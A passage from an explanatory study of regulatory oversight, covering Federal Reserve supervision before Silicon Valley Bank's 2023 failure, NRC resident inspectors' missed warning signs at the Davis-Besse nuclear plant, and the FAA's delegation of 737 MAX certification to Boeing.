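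Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, tested whether a bank's rating depends on who examines it. Many American banks have a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. The bank and the rules are the same at each turn, so a persistent difference in ratings must come largely from the supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. In their summary of this research, Kandrac and Schlusche add that banks delayed corrections until the stricter supervisor arrived, and that the number of examiners did not explain the state supervisors' leniency.

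This design rules out most differences between banks as the explanation, so it confirms that a bank's rating can depend on who examines it. It cannot establish whether the stricter supervisor was right or too harsh.

The studies are good evidence that supervisors reduce ordinary risk-taking, but weaker evidence that they reduce rare and unusual dangers. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, doubts that supervision is effective enough to catch serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. His reason is that three of the 25 largest American banks failed within a few months in 2023, starting with Silicon Valley Bank.

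### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and start-ups, and it quadrupled in size in a few years. Its customers deposited far more than they borrowed, and SVB put much of the money into long-dated government and government-backed bonds. These bonds made up about twice as large a share of its assets as at similar banks. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in market interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. As rates rose in 2022, SVB gave up the hedges that had protected it.

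SVB also had an unusually high share of uninsured deposits, 94% compared with about 45% across the industry. Federal insurance covers only part of a large deposit. Customers with uninsured money have a strong reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

None of this broke the capital rules, because US rules allowed all but the largest banks to leave losses on unsold bonds out of their regulatory capital. At the end of 2022 SVB reported $15 billion of equity. If it had valued its bonds at market prices, its equity would have been minus $3 billion. Britain's Pillar 2A capital requirement exists partly to cover this kind of interest-rate risk.

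On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds with a book value of $24 billion at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. That evening the bank told regulators it expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised SVB, reviewed its own conduct. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, published the review in April 2023 along with many letters that would normally have stayed confidential.

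#### What supervisors found, and when

Different teams supervised SVB as it grew. Its assets passed $10 billion about 15 years before it failed. At that size, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the Federal Reserve moves a bank into regional supervision, with closer oversight and more senior examiners. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021 and moved again, to the team for large banks, which had to learn about a bank that was still changing. The Federal Reserve's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later found that the earlier team had lacked the expertise for a bank growing so fast.

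The new team soon issued findings, which American supervisors call "matters requiring attention". According to Barr's review, it issued six about liquidity in late 2021, covering SVB's stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. Three more followed in May 2022, on the board, risk management and internal audit. That summer supervisors rated the bank's governance and controls deficient. They did not issue a finding about interest-rate risk until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. At that point it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

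A count like this can mislead because it gives a missing document the same weight as a threat to the bank's survival. Supervisors made no early finding on some of SVB's most serious problems.

#### Failure to see

Tarullo finds no sign in the published letters that supervisors understood how badly rising interest rates could hurt SVB, even though the Federal Reserve itself raised its main rate by 0.75 percentage points at each of four meetings in 2022. The Inspector General concluded that the type of bond SVB held had apparently reassured them. The US government was almost certain to repay, so the bonds looked safe, but after rates rose SVB would get less for them if it had to sell before they matured.

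Supervisors also did not recognise the danger of SVB having so many customers in one industry. When investors cut funding for start-ups in 2022, many of SVB's customers began to draw on their deposits at the same time. The supervisors were examining how SVB managed its liquidity and paid much less attention to how much liquidity it had.

#### Failure to act

Supervisors had other warnings. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to cover the withdrawals its own stress test projected over 30 days, and it fell short. Supervisors took no action and appear to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real.

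When SVB's models gave unfavourable results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions rather than its business. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed it up.

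These mistakes call for different remedies. A supervisor who does not understand how a bond portfolio loses value needs training or an expert colleague. One who understands the problem but waits another six months to act needs a deadline, or a superior who will support them in confronting the bank.

#### Why escalation was slow

Fortune (2023) reports that Barr blamed a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on management. He traced that culture to a 2018 law that loosened regulation for banks with less than $250 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve weakened its own rules for such banks a year later. The Inspector General's account also suggests that senior officials had made formal enforcement harder to start, so supervisors could still write findings but would struggle to turn an ignored finding into an order.

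The 2018 law remains the most disputed part of this explanation. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that SVB's managers and supervisors failed, but lists inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening as the third cause, where Barr had listed the law. The two accounts are compatible, because rising rates caused the losses and weak supervision let SVB stay exposed to those rates for longer.

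The published record contains little about the discussions among supervisors, so outsiders cannot fully determine who delayed action. They often cannot tell, for example, whether a junior official raised the right concern and a superior dismissed it. Tarullo also cautions that decisions that were difficult but reasonable at the time can look foolish once the bank has failed.

### The dispute over the lesson

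Barr concluded that supervisors should act faster and with more force, saying they had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, suggested a clearer procedure for escalating concerns. Tarullo thinks such a procedure could name the officials who must decide and set them a deadline. Although this would not give officials more courage, it would leave a record of who had delayed.

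Regulators were failing to get known problems fixed long before SVB. The New Republic's *The Truth About Banking Regulation?*, an opinion piece, cites GAO figures on 72 savings and loan associations that regulators knew to be in trouble in the 1980s. About half received only a warning, and in 70% of those cases nobody corrected the problem.

The opposing view is that SVB's supervisors focused on the wrong things. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, wants supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's processes and documentation. The SVB record gives her view some support, because supervisors issued findings about committees, audits and the design of stress tests for a year before they issued one about the bonds.

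Tarullo accepts part of this criticism but explains it without assuming that supervisors are lazy or timid. Senior officials cannot watch every supervisor at every bank, so they issue lists of priorities. A supervisor who works through the list has done what the agency asked. Leaving it to pursue an unfamiliar concern risks neglecting a listed item or being embarrassed when superiors refuse to support the effort. If the bank learns of the refusal, it may also take the supervisor less seriously.

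A given bank is unlikely to fail in any given year, but the damage to a career is immediate. So the list grows, and supervisors have less time for anything not on it. They may also write up minor faults to show their superiors that they are being vigilant. As a result, supervisors can annoy well-run banks and miss the danger that makes another fail. Tarullo bases part of this account on conversations with supervisors, which he admits were unscientific, but the account fits SVB well.

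Another answer is to rely less on supervisors. In *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, Feldberg, Mott and Cetina (2025) blame the rules. If SVB had been required to deduct its bond losses from capital, its reports would have shown the shortage without a supervisor having to spot it. This is the easiest lesson to act on. The agencies proposed such a change in 2023 and again in March 2026, in a proposal that was otherwise much friendlier to banks.

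Supervisors would still need judgment even if the rules were better. Tarullo gives the example of an early international rule that required no capital for credit lines lasting up to a year, which led banks to offer many lines that lasted just under a year. He argues that the proper job of supervisors today is to find practices like this, which comply with a rule but defeat its purpose. Without supervisors doing this, capital and liquidity requirements would have to be high enough to cover every such practice, which would reduce lending or push it towards firms outside banking regulation.

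Tarullo would also like the agencies to experiment with AI, though he acknowledges the idea is speculative. A model with access to confidential bank data could flag anomalies, and supervisors would have to investigate each one and file a report on their decision. The duty to respond may matter more than the model, since the Federal Reserve already had a model that flagged SVB's liquidity.

### How US agencies have narrowed supervisors' discretion

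Since 2025, President Trump's appointees have adopted much of the case against process findings. American law allows bank regulators to order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase that supervisors have traditionally read broadly. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed to define the phrase. A practice would generally qualify only if continuing it would be likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition. The proposal also covers matters requiring attention. The Federal Reserve did not join it, but Bowman has said that her agency's supervision follows the same standard.

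The Federal Reserve made several changes of its own:

- **Ratings.** Since November 2025 a large bank can count as "well managed" even if supervisors rate its governance and controls as deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory.
- **Staff.** In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.
- **Horizontal reviews.** Under a memorandum of April 2026, supervisors need specific approval for each one.
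- **Stress tests.** The Federal Reserve now seeks public comment on the models and scenarios for its annual tests, so banks see in advance what they will face. It announced this change in December 2024, before Trump took office.

The agencies' main reason is that supervisors had lost sight of what makes banks fail. Banks had also complained for years that supervisors issued findings on trivial matters and insisted on a favourite "best practice" when a bank's own method worked as well. Tarullo thinks some of these complaints are justified.

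Another objection to discretionary supervision is one of principle. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, quote Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision in Trump's first term, who said in 2020 that it "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". He meant that most dealings between supervisors and banks take place outside the usual legal safeguards. The law professor Jeremy Kress called the policies of that period a "war on supervision". Conti-Brown and Vanatta think neither side will win permanently, because supervision has always been an unstable compromise between fixed rules and free discretion.

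Tarullo objects that a bank can appear to comply with the capital rules and still be much less safe than those rules intend. SVB's capital ratios were well above the minimum until shortly before it failed, but faults of process, such as the empty risk officer's post and the altered models, were visible months earlier. In the summer of 2022 supervisors rated SVB's governance as deficient but its capital and liquidity as acceptable. A large bank with that combination of ratings could count as well managed today. The governance rating gave supervisors grounds to demand more of SVB, although it did not prevent the failure.

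Limiting horizontal reviews also has a drawback, because these reviews can expose an outlier, and SVB was one in both its bonds and its deposits. Tarullo does agree that supervisors should not use the reviews to impose identical procedures on every bank. Publishing the stress tests helps banks prepare for the test itself and improve their scores without becoming safer, as the mortgage-selling bank did.

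He also objects to how the agencies have made some of these changes. Officials who want banks to take more risk can propose a weaker capital rule and defend it in public, or they can achieve much the same result by telling supervisors to stop asking certain questions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the second approach has changed. For example, they cannot know whether the "processes" that now matter less include checking the models that banks use to calculate their own capital. A bank that thinks its supervisor is too strict can complain to the agency or to a member of Congress, but few outsiders can detect a supervisor who is too lenient.

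A 30% staff cut is far smaller than the loss in the savings and loan study, where a district lost almost every supervisor, and the Federal Reserve may be able to absorb it by dropping low-value work. But in the 1980s the associations' reported capital rose while their risks were growing, so healthy capital ratios in the first few years after the cuts would be weak evidence that the cuts had done no harm.

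## How resident inspectors oversee nuclear plants, and what they missed at Davis-Besse

The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974. According to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), the trial ended in October 1976, and the NRC formally adopted the program in 1977 and had 20 inspectors at plants in 1978. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the NRC expanded the program faster, and by 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site.

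### An inspector's ordinary work

Federal regulations require a plant to give NRC staff free access and whatever equipment they need to inspect it. Every day, resident inspectors check the control room and then walk through parts of the plant, where they may see something missing from the records, such as a puddle under a valve. They also report by telephone to the NRC's regional office, which supervises them.

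Much of what resident inspectors read is corrective-action records. When workers find a fault, the company is supposed to write a report, decide how serious the fault is and fix it. A plant can produce several hundred of these reports a month, so inspectors skim them and follow up only a few. An inspector who misjudges a report while skimming may never see the fault it describes.

Plant staff usually do not know which activities the residents will watch. NRC's *Module 7*, a description of the inspection programme from about 2010, adds that residents must spend at least 50 hours on inspections between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., when few managers are around. Specialists from the four regional offices examine particular subjects in more depth, and the NRC announces their visits in advance. Residents are generalists, so the arrangement depends on them recognising when they need a specialist.

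The inspectors' assessments are public, unlike the Prudential Regulation Authority's letters to banks. They appear in quarterly reports, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Outsiders can therefore read what inspectors chose to report, but not any observations they left out.

### Judgment inside a numerical frame

Until 1998 the NRC periodically gave each plant separate ratings for broad areas such as operations and maintenance, under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Ratings this broad depend heavily on the opinions of the officials who award them. The NRC used an interim review for two years, then introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. It wanted objective measurements, responses that were predictable and consistent from plant to plant, and assessments that the public and the industry could understand.

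Under the new process, inspectors still choose much of what they examine. Every plant receives a minimum set of inspections, called the baseline programme, and each procedure specifies how many items to check. If a procedure calls for checks on safety pumps, the inspectors decide which pumps. They use a computer model of the plant to find the equipment whose failure would most increase the risk of an accident, then adjust their choice based on what they know about the plant.

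If inspectors find a fault that results from poor performance, the NRC grades it. For most faults in reactor equipment, the grade depends on core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor's fuel. The NRC estimates how much the fault added to that chance and assigns a colour, with the boundaries between colours a factor of ten apart.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | NRC's description | Usual extra inspection |
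|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | Very low safety significance | None |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | Low to moderate | Check the company's analysis of the cause |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | Substantial | A wider check, often by a team, of how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | High | A large team of specialists examines many parts of the plant's operations |

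As an invented example, suppose a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year. Inspectors discover that an emergency pump was broken for a month without anybody noticing, which raised the frequency to 76 in a million per year. The increase of 36 in a million per year lasted for a twelfth of a year, so the fault added 3 in a million to the chance of core damage.

The result is a white finding. The NRC then consults the Action Matrix, a table that sets its response by the number and colour of a plant's findings. For a single white finding, regional inspectors visit to check that the company has identified why the pump failed and why nobody noticed. If the company has blamed a careless mechanic when the maintenance instructions were wrong, the inspectors can reject the explanation. Several white findings together can trigger the response for a yellow one. Senior officials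 may depart from the matrix only with the approval of the agency's top staff manager.

The numbers limit discretion but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide when the pump broke, and the company and the NRC may disagree. If it had been broken for a week, the same arithmetic would give about 0.7 in a million and a green finding. Six months would give 18 in a million and a yellow finding. The model also can't be used to grade a fault unless an inspector has pursued it.

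Companies also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC colour-codes in the same way. A plant whose findings and indicators are all green receives only the baseline programme and certain special inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report to Congress, criticised the process for missing early signs of deteriorating safety. Its main evidence was the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which received only green grades from April 2000 until March 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel lid of its reactor.

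### The hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear plant in which water under high pressure cools the fuel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The plant's fuel sat inside a steel vessel whose lid, called the head, was more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the head, most of them for the rods that slow or stop the reaction.

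The nozzles were made of an alloy that can crack. When water escapes through a crack, it usually turns to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little damage. But if the acid stays wet, it can eat through ordinary steel at up to four inches a year. Engineers had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts.

In early March 2002, while the plant was shut down, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but leaking acid had dissolved the steel beside the nozzle and left a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

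If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the vessel. Emergency systems exist to replace lost water, but if they had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated in 2004 that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost its owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million in repairs, operations and replacement electricity.

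### What the inspectors on site missed

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that by the spring of 2000 the resident inspectors knew most, and perhaps all, of the facts they needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking.

The resident inspectors knew the reactor was losing water. Before mid-1998 the unexplained leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose as high as 0.8 gallons a minute, mainly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy dealt with the valve in 1999, the leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, well above its old level but far below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute.

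Boric acid was also spreading through the air of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. It clogged the air coolers so badly that workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although they had seldom needed cleaning before. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but workers now sometimes had to replace them every day. In 1999 the filters began to collect reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified the dust as rust, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building. The laboratory thought the rust probably came from a very small steam leak.

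Finally, workers had found boric acid on the head itself during three successive refuelling shutdowns, in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The company's April 2000 report included photographs and described an estimated 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had run out through openings around the head. The senior resident inspector knew at the time that the company had found acid on the head, but he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals and was not sure which report he had read. A FirstEnergy official told GAO he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. That inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought the condition significant anyway.

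This happened partly because the inspectors did not understand what red-brown acid meant. They also thought they already had an explanation, because FirstEnergy blamed the acid on the relief valve and on leaks from flanges, the bolted joints above the head. Both causes were plausible, since the plant had a long history of leaking flanges, but neither fitted the evidence well. Steam from the relief valve would have carried relatively little boric acid, and an inspection in 1999 had found no leaking flanges. The task force found no sign that anyone at the NRC had tested these explanations properly.

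Trust in the company also weakened oversight. In 1999 the senior resident had inspected FirstEnergy's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion after acid damaged a valve. He judged the programme favourably, so the following year he assumed that the company would deal with the acid on the head. But workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, before finishing the job, and reinstalled the head on schedule. Some managers knew that acid remained. The company's quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading a report on it, without having seen the head or watched the work.

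The inspectors had some excuse. They had hundreds of other reports to consider, the measured leakage was within the limit for leaks from an unknown source, and company records indicated that the head was clean. The NRC also argued to GAO that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. But a resident inspector, unlike an official in a distant office, can check such information in person. The residents at Davis-Besse had the access they needed but did not use it to inspect the head. The Co-operative Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake when the bank told them how it was accounting for its computer system and none of them asked what the change meant.

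### What the regional office missed

Other people also had the residents' information. The residents had described the leakage or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999, and in the last they wrote that nobody knew where the rust was coming from. Their immediate supervisor in the regional office recorded the clogged coolers and filters in his daily logbook for about three years. He usually raised such matters at staff meetings that senior managers attended. Most of those managers later said they did not remember hearing about the problems, and none ordered an inspection to find the leak.

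The region was also short of people. For most of a year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 until May 2000, it had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse. Managers were concentrating on other plants with known problems. They regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer", so they discussed Davis-Besse less in their assessment meetings. This made sense only if the reputation was accurate, and paying less attention gave the region fewer chances to discover that it was not.

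Specialists came close to finding the problem. During the 2000 shutdown, a regional inspector watched tests of a weld on the head in the same week that FirstEnergy filmed heavy acid deposits there, but he did not remember seeing any. In August 1998 the region inspected how the plant corrected its faults, and it did not do so again until February 2001. The 2001 team chose which cases to review from a list of brief summaries. The summary for the 15 gallons of red-brown acid mentioned only "boric acid leakage from the weep holes", and the team did not pick it. Neither the residents nor regional managers had suggested looking into the leak.

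The region had also missed an earlier chance. After the valve damage in 1999, the NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation, and the company promised to improve its corrosion programme and train its staff. NRC inspectors reviewed the plans but never checked whether the company had carried them out properly. Some of the staff who later dealt with the head had not received the training.

The move to the Reactor Oversight Process made the signs less visible, though it did not cause these failures, most of which began earlier. Under the new rules, inspection reports could discuss only matters of more than minor significance, so the leakage and rust disappeared from them. The leakage indicator stayed green below 0.5 gallons a minute, and FirstEnergy later estimated the leak beside the hole at 0.025 gallons a minute. The process also ended a category of optional inspections that regional offices could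 use to pursue a suspicion. It came into force during the 2000 shutdown, and the residents told the task force that learning the new system had taken extra effort.

### What headquarters decided

NRC headquarters knew more than the residents about cracked nozzles but less about the acid at Davis-Besse. French engineers had found a cracked nozzle in 1991. In 1993 the NRC agreed with the American industry that such cracks were not an immediate danger, because workers looking for boric acid would notice a leak before it did serious harm. France adopted a much stricter inspection programme and began replacing reactor heads. Some NRC staff knew of tests showing that leaking acid could dissolve steel quickly, but many did not. In 1999 the agency closed the office that analysed what went wrong at operating plants and divided its work among other offices.

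In spring 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off and shoot out of the head. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut Davis-Besse down for refuelling.

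NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. They had good reason to suspect a leak, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The law forbade any leak of this kind, but officials believed they needed direct proof before they could order a shutdown on that ground. They could get it only by inspecting the nozzles, which required a shutdown. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once, in 1987, after it caught control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

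Officials had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so they used their guidance for changes to a plant's licence. It contains five safety principles: the plant should meet the inspection requirements, keep several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the parts in question. In September 2001 the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the inspection requirements, and they later doubted that it met those.

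At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and name an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The agency accepted them and learned only afterwards that the operator would also have other duties. Some staff were uneasy about the delay, but none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off before February.

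Officials also estimated the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of water, at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the fuel, at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a chance of fuel damage of about 54 in a million per year. The borrowed guidance generally ruled out any change that added more than 10 in a million. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the added chance at about 5 in a million, although seven fifty-seconds of the annual figure is closer to 7. The NRC's guidance for relaxing a plant's technical limits suggested a maximum of 0.5 in a million.

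NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. GAO's expert consultants thought the true risk was higher still, because the estimate left out corrosion. They also thought a proper calculation of the uncertainty would have shown that the estimate had little value. Afterwards, one NRC official said he had ignored the estimate, while others said they had largely relied on it.

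The NRC did not record the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter. Supervisors who don't record their reasons may be unable to defend even a sound judgment later.

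The hole had been growing for at least four years, so the decision to wait did not create it. If headquarters had issued the order, FirstEnergy would have found the hole only about seven weeks earlier. Headquarters also deserves some credit, because workers found the hole during nozzle inspections it had requested. If they had instead cleaned the head as poorly as in 2000 and restarted the plant, the next refuelling would probably have been two years away, long after the NRC thought the head might fail. The residents and their regional managers therefore missed the better chance to prevent the damage. Headquarters accepted a risk above its own guidelines, without knowing about the rust and acid that would have made the risk look much worse.

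### Reforms after Davis-Besse

The task force made 51 recommendations. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two of them in November 2002. By March 2004 the agency had carried out 21. The main changes were:

- **Reactor heads.** The NRC required companies to examine them much more thoroughly.
- **Inspectors.** It trained them to recognise boric acid corrosion and cracking, and revised its guidance on how to follow up problems that a company has already identified.
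- **Promises.** It revised its guidance to make sure that companies carry out the changes they have promised.
- **Coverage.** It began to measure how much of the year each site had qualified resident inspectors in post, and to investigate any site below 90%.

According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*, coverage fell below 90% at nine sites in 2007 and at none in 2012. Over the same period, the median resident inspector's nuclear experience outside the agency fell from 10.4 years to 4, because the NRC was recruiting more people straight from college. The experience figures exclude senior residents, whose outside experience barely changed. The NRC saw no harm to its oversight, but keeping posts filled does not guarantee that inspectors will recognise warning signs such as the rust-coloured acid at Davis-Besse.

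Good technical support could make up for some inexperience, but the results on support were weaker. Lochbaum, an industry critic who once taught reactor technology at the NRC, reports a 2014 survey by the agency's Inspector General in which only 52% of resident inspectors felt they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. One in five could not easily work out whom to ask at headquarters. Twelve years after Davis-Besse, a resident who saw an odd-looking deposit might still have had trouble finding the right expert.

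GAO also wanted the NRC to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant and to find a way of detecting early declines in how a company approaches safety. The NRC rejected both ideas, saying that its shutdown guidance was sufficient and that watching for early declines would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that the NRC could analyse changes in a company's behaviour without telling managers how to run their plants. The PRA already does something similar when it assesses whether a bank's risk department has any influence.

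The NRC had strong reason to examine FirstEnergy's management and safety culture before the damage at Davis-Besse was found. The company had cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, repeatedly restarted the reactor with known leaks, and put off for about a decade a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. After the damage was found, the NRC made FirstEnergy assess its safety culture before the restart in 2004 and every year for five years afterwards. By 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the organisational problems behind the incident.

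### The inspection rules since July 2025

A new version of the inspection manual took effect on 1 July 2025. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) describes on-site inspections as the most effective kind, and the NRC expects most inspections to be done that way. Inspectors may work remotely, and the NRC can change the programme if a pandemic or similar event keeps them away from the plant.

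The manual also limits the growth of baseline inspection hours. New inspection work should, where possible, replace existing work or fit within it, and a proposed increase should normally come with cuts elsewhere. Inspectors may check more than the minimum number of items if, for example, the equipment is especially important or the company is performing badly. If they see no value in extra checks, they should stop at the minimum. They may do less than the minimum if the plant has not done anything suitable for them to watch.

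These rules save time at well-run plants, but they make it important to know which plants are well run. In 2000 an inspector who thought Davis-Besse was a good performer would have seen little reason to do more than the minimum. A regional office can still send more inspectors to a plant with significant problems, but only after someone has recognised those problems.

The manual also warns inspectors not to rely on risk rankings alone when choosing what to inspect, because the rankings may not fully reflect the importance of barriers that hold in radioactive material, or of passive parts, which work without moving or switching on. A reactor head is both a barrier and a passive part.

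The NRC is less cautious about companies' promises. When it writes to companies about a hazard and they reply with what they will do, inspectors do not have to check that they did it unless headquarters issues a special instruction. The NRC wrote to companies about boric acid in 1988 and about cracked nozzles in 1997. After the second letter, it never checked whether FirstEnergy had any plans to improve its nozzle inspections.

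## How the FAA delegated certification to Boeing, and what went wrong with the 737 MAX

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were government employees who trusted the plant's owner too much. In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on the manufacturer by design, delegating work to unit members on its staff. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

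The most detailed public account used here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, often in a prosecutorial tone, but the report cites internal Boeing and FAA documents for most of its main claims. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA and the rest of the department, published a separate timeline of the certification in June 2020.

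### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer must show, by testing or analysis, that its design meets FAA standards on everything from the strength of the wings to the flammability of the seats. If FAA employees checked all of this themselves, the agency would need specialists in every field, and many would have little to do between projects. The manufacturer already employs such specialists, and they know the design better than an outsider could. Delegation also lets a project continue without waiting for an official to review each routine test report.

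The FAA has used company engineers in this way for decades. Under the older system, it appointed them individually and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to the company itself. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the members of its ODA unit, while a much smaller FAA office oversaw the arrangement.

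This put a layer of company management between the engineers and the FAA. Engineers who had doubts about a design could once go straight to the FAA official who had appointed them, but in the ODA they would naturally go to a Boeing manager. Some unit members were also Boeing's experts on the subjects they judged, so they might advise colleagues on a design and later assess it for the FAA.

### How work passes to the company during a project

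At the start of a project, the manufacturer divides the work into certification plans. Each plan covers one part of the aircraft and sets out which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA then decides which plans to keep and which to delegate.

Suppose Boeing has redesigned a fuel pump. Its engineers test the pump and write a report, and a unit member compares the report with the standard. If the FAA has delegated the plan, the unit member can approve the report on the government's behalf. Otherwise, the unit member can only recommend approval, and an FAA engineer decides. The FAA can keep a plan at first and delegate it once it is comfortable with the design. The FAA itself issues the final certificate for a new model.

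The FAA tries to review whatever is new or especially dangerous itself, which works only if it knows what is new. On the MAX, it concentrated on the larger engines and the changes to the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, a news account of the inspector general's timeline. As the project went on, the FAA delegated more of the plans to Boeing, including work on the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes.

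Boeing could also avoid some current standards because the MAX was legally a new version of an old aircraft. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that certificate. Under the "changed product rule", a manufacturer must generally bring the parts it changes up to current standards, but it can ask for an exception where this would be impractical. Newly designed airliners since 1982 have commonly had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA agreed with Boeing that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and granted an exception for the crew alerting system. The pilots in both crashes faced several alarms at once without such a display.

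### The promise of no simulator training

Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and promised airlines that their existing 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA ranks the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft on a scale from Level A, which can consist of reading printed material, to Level E. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer.

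Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The chief project engineer told the House committee that Level B training was a design objective. Any new feature that pilots might need to practise was therefore a commercial problem. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a computer-generated airspeed reading, which pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the idea, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning that assumption.

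### MCAS, from first design to certification

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail. MCAS relied mainly on an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the aircraft that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down.

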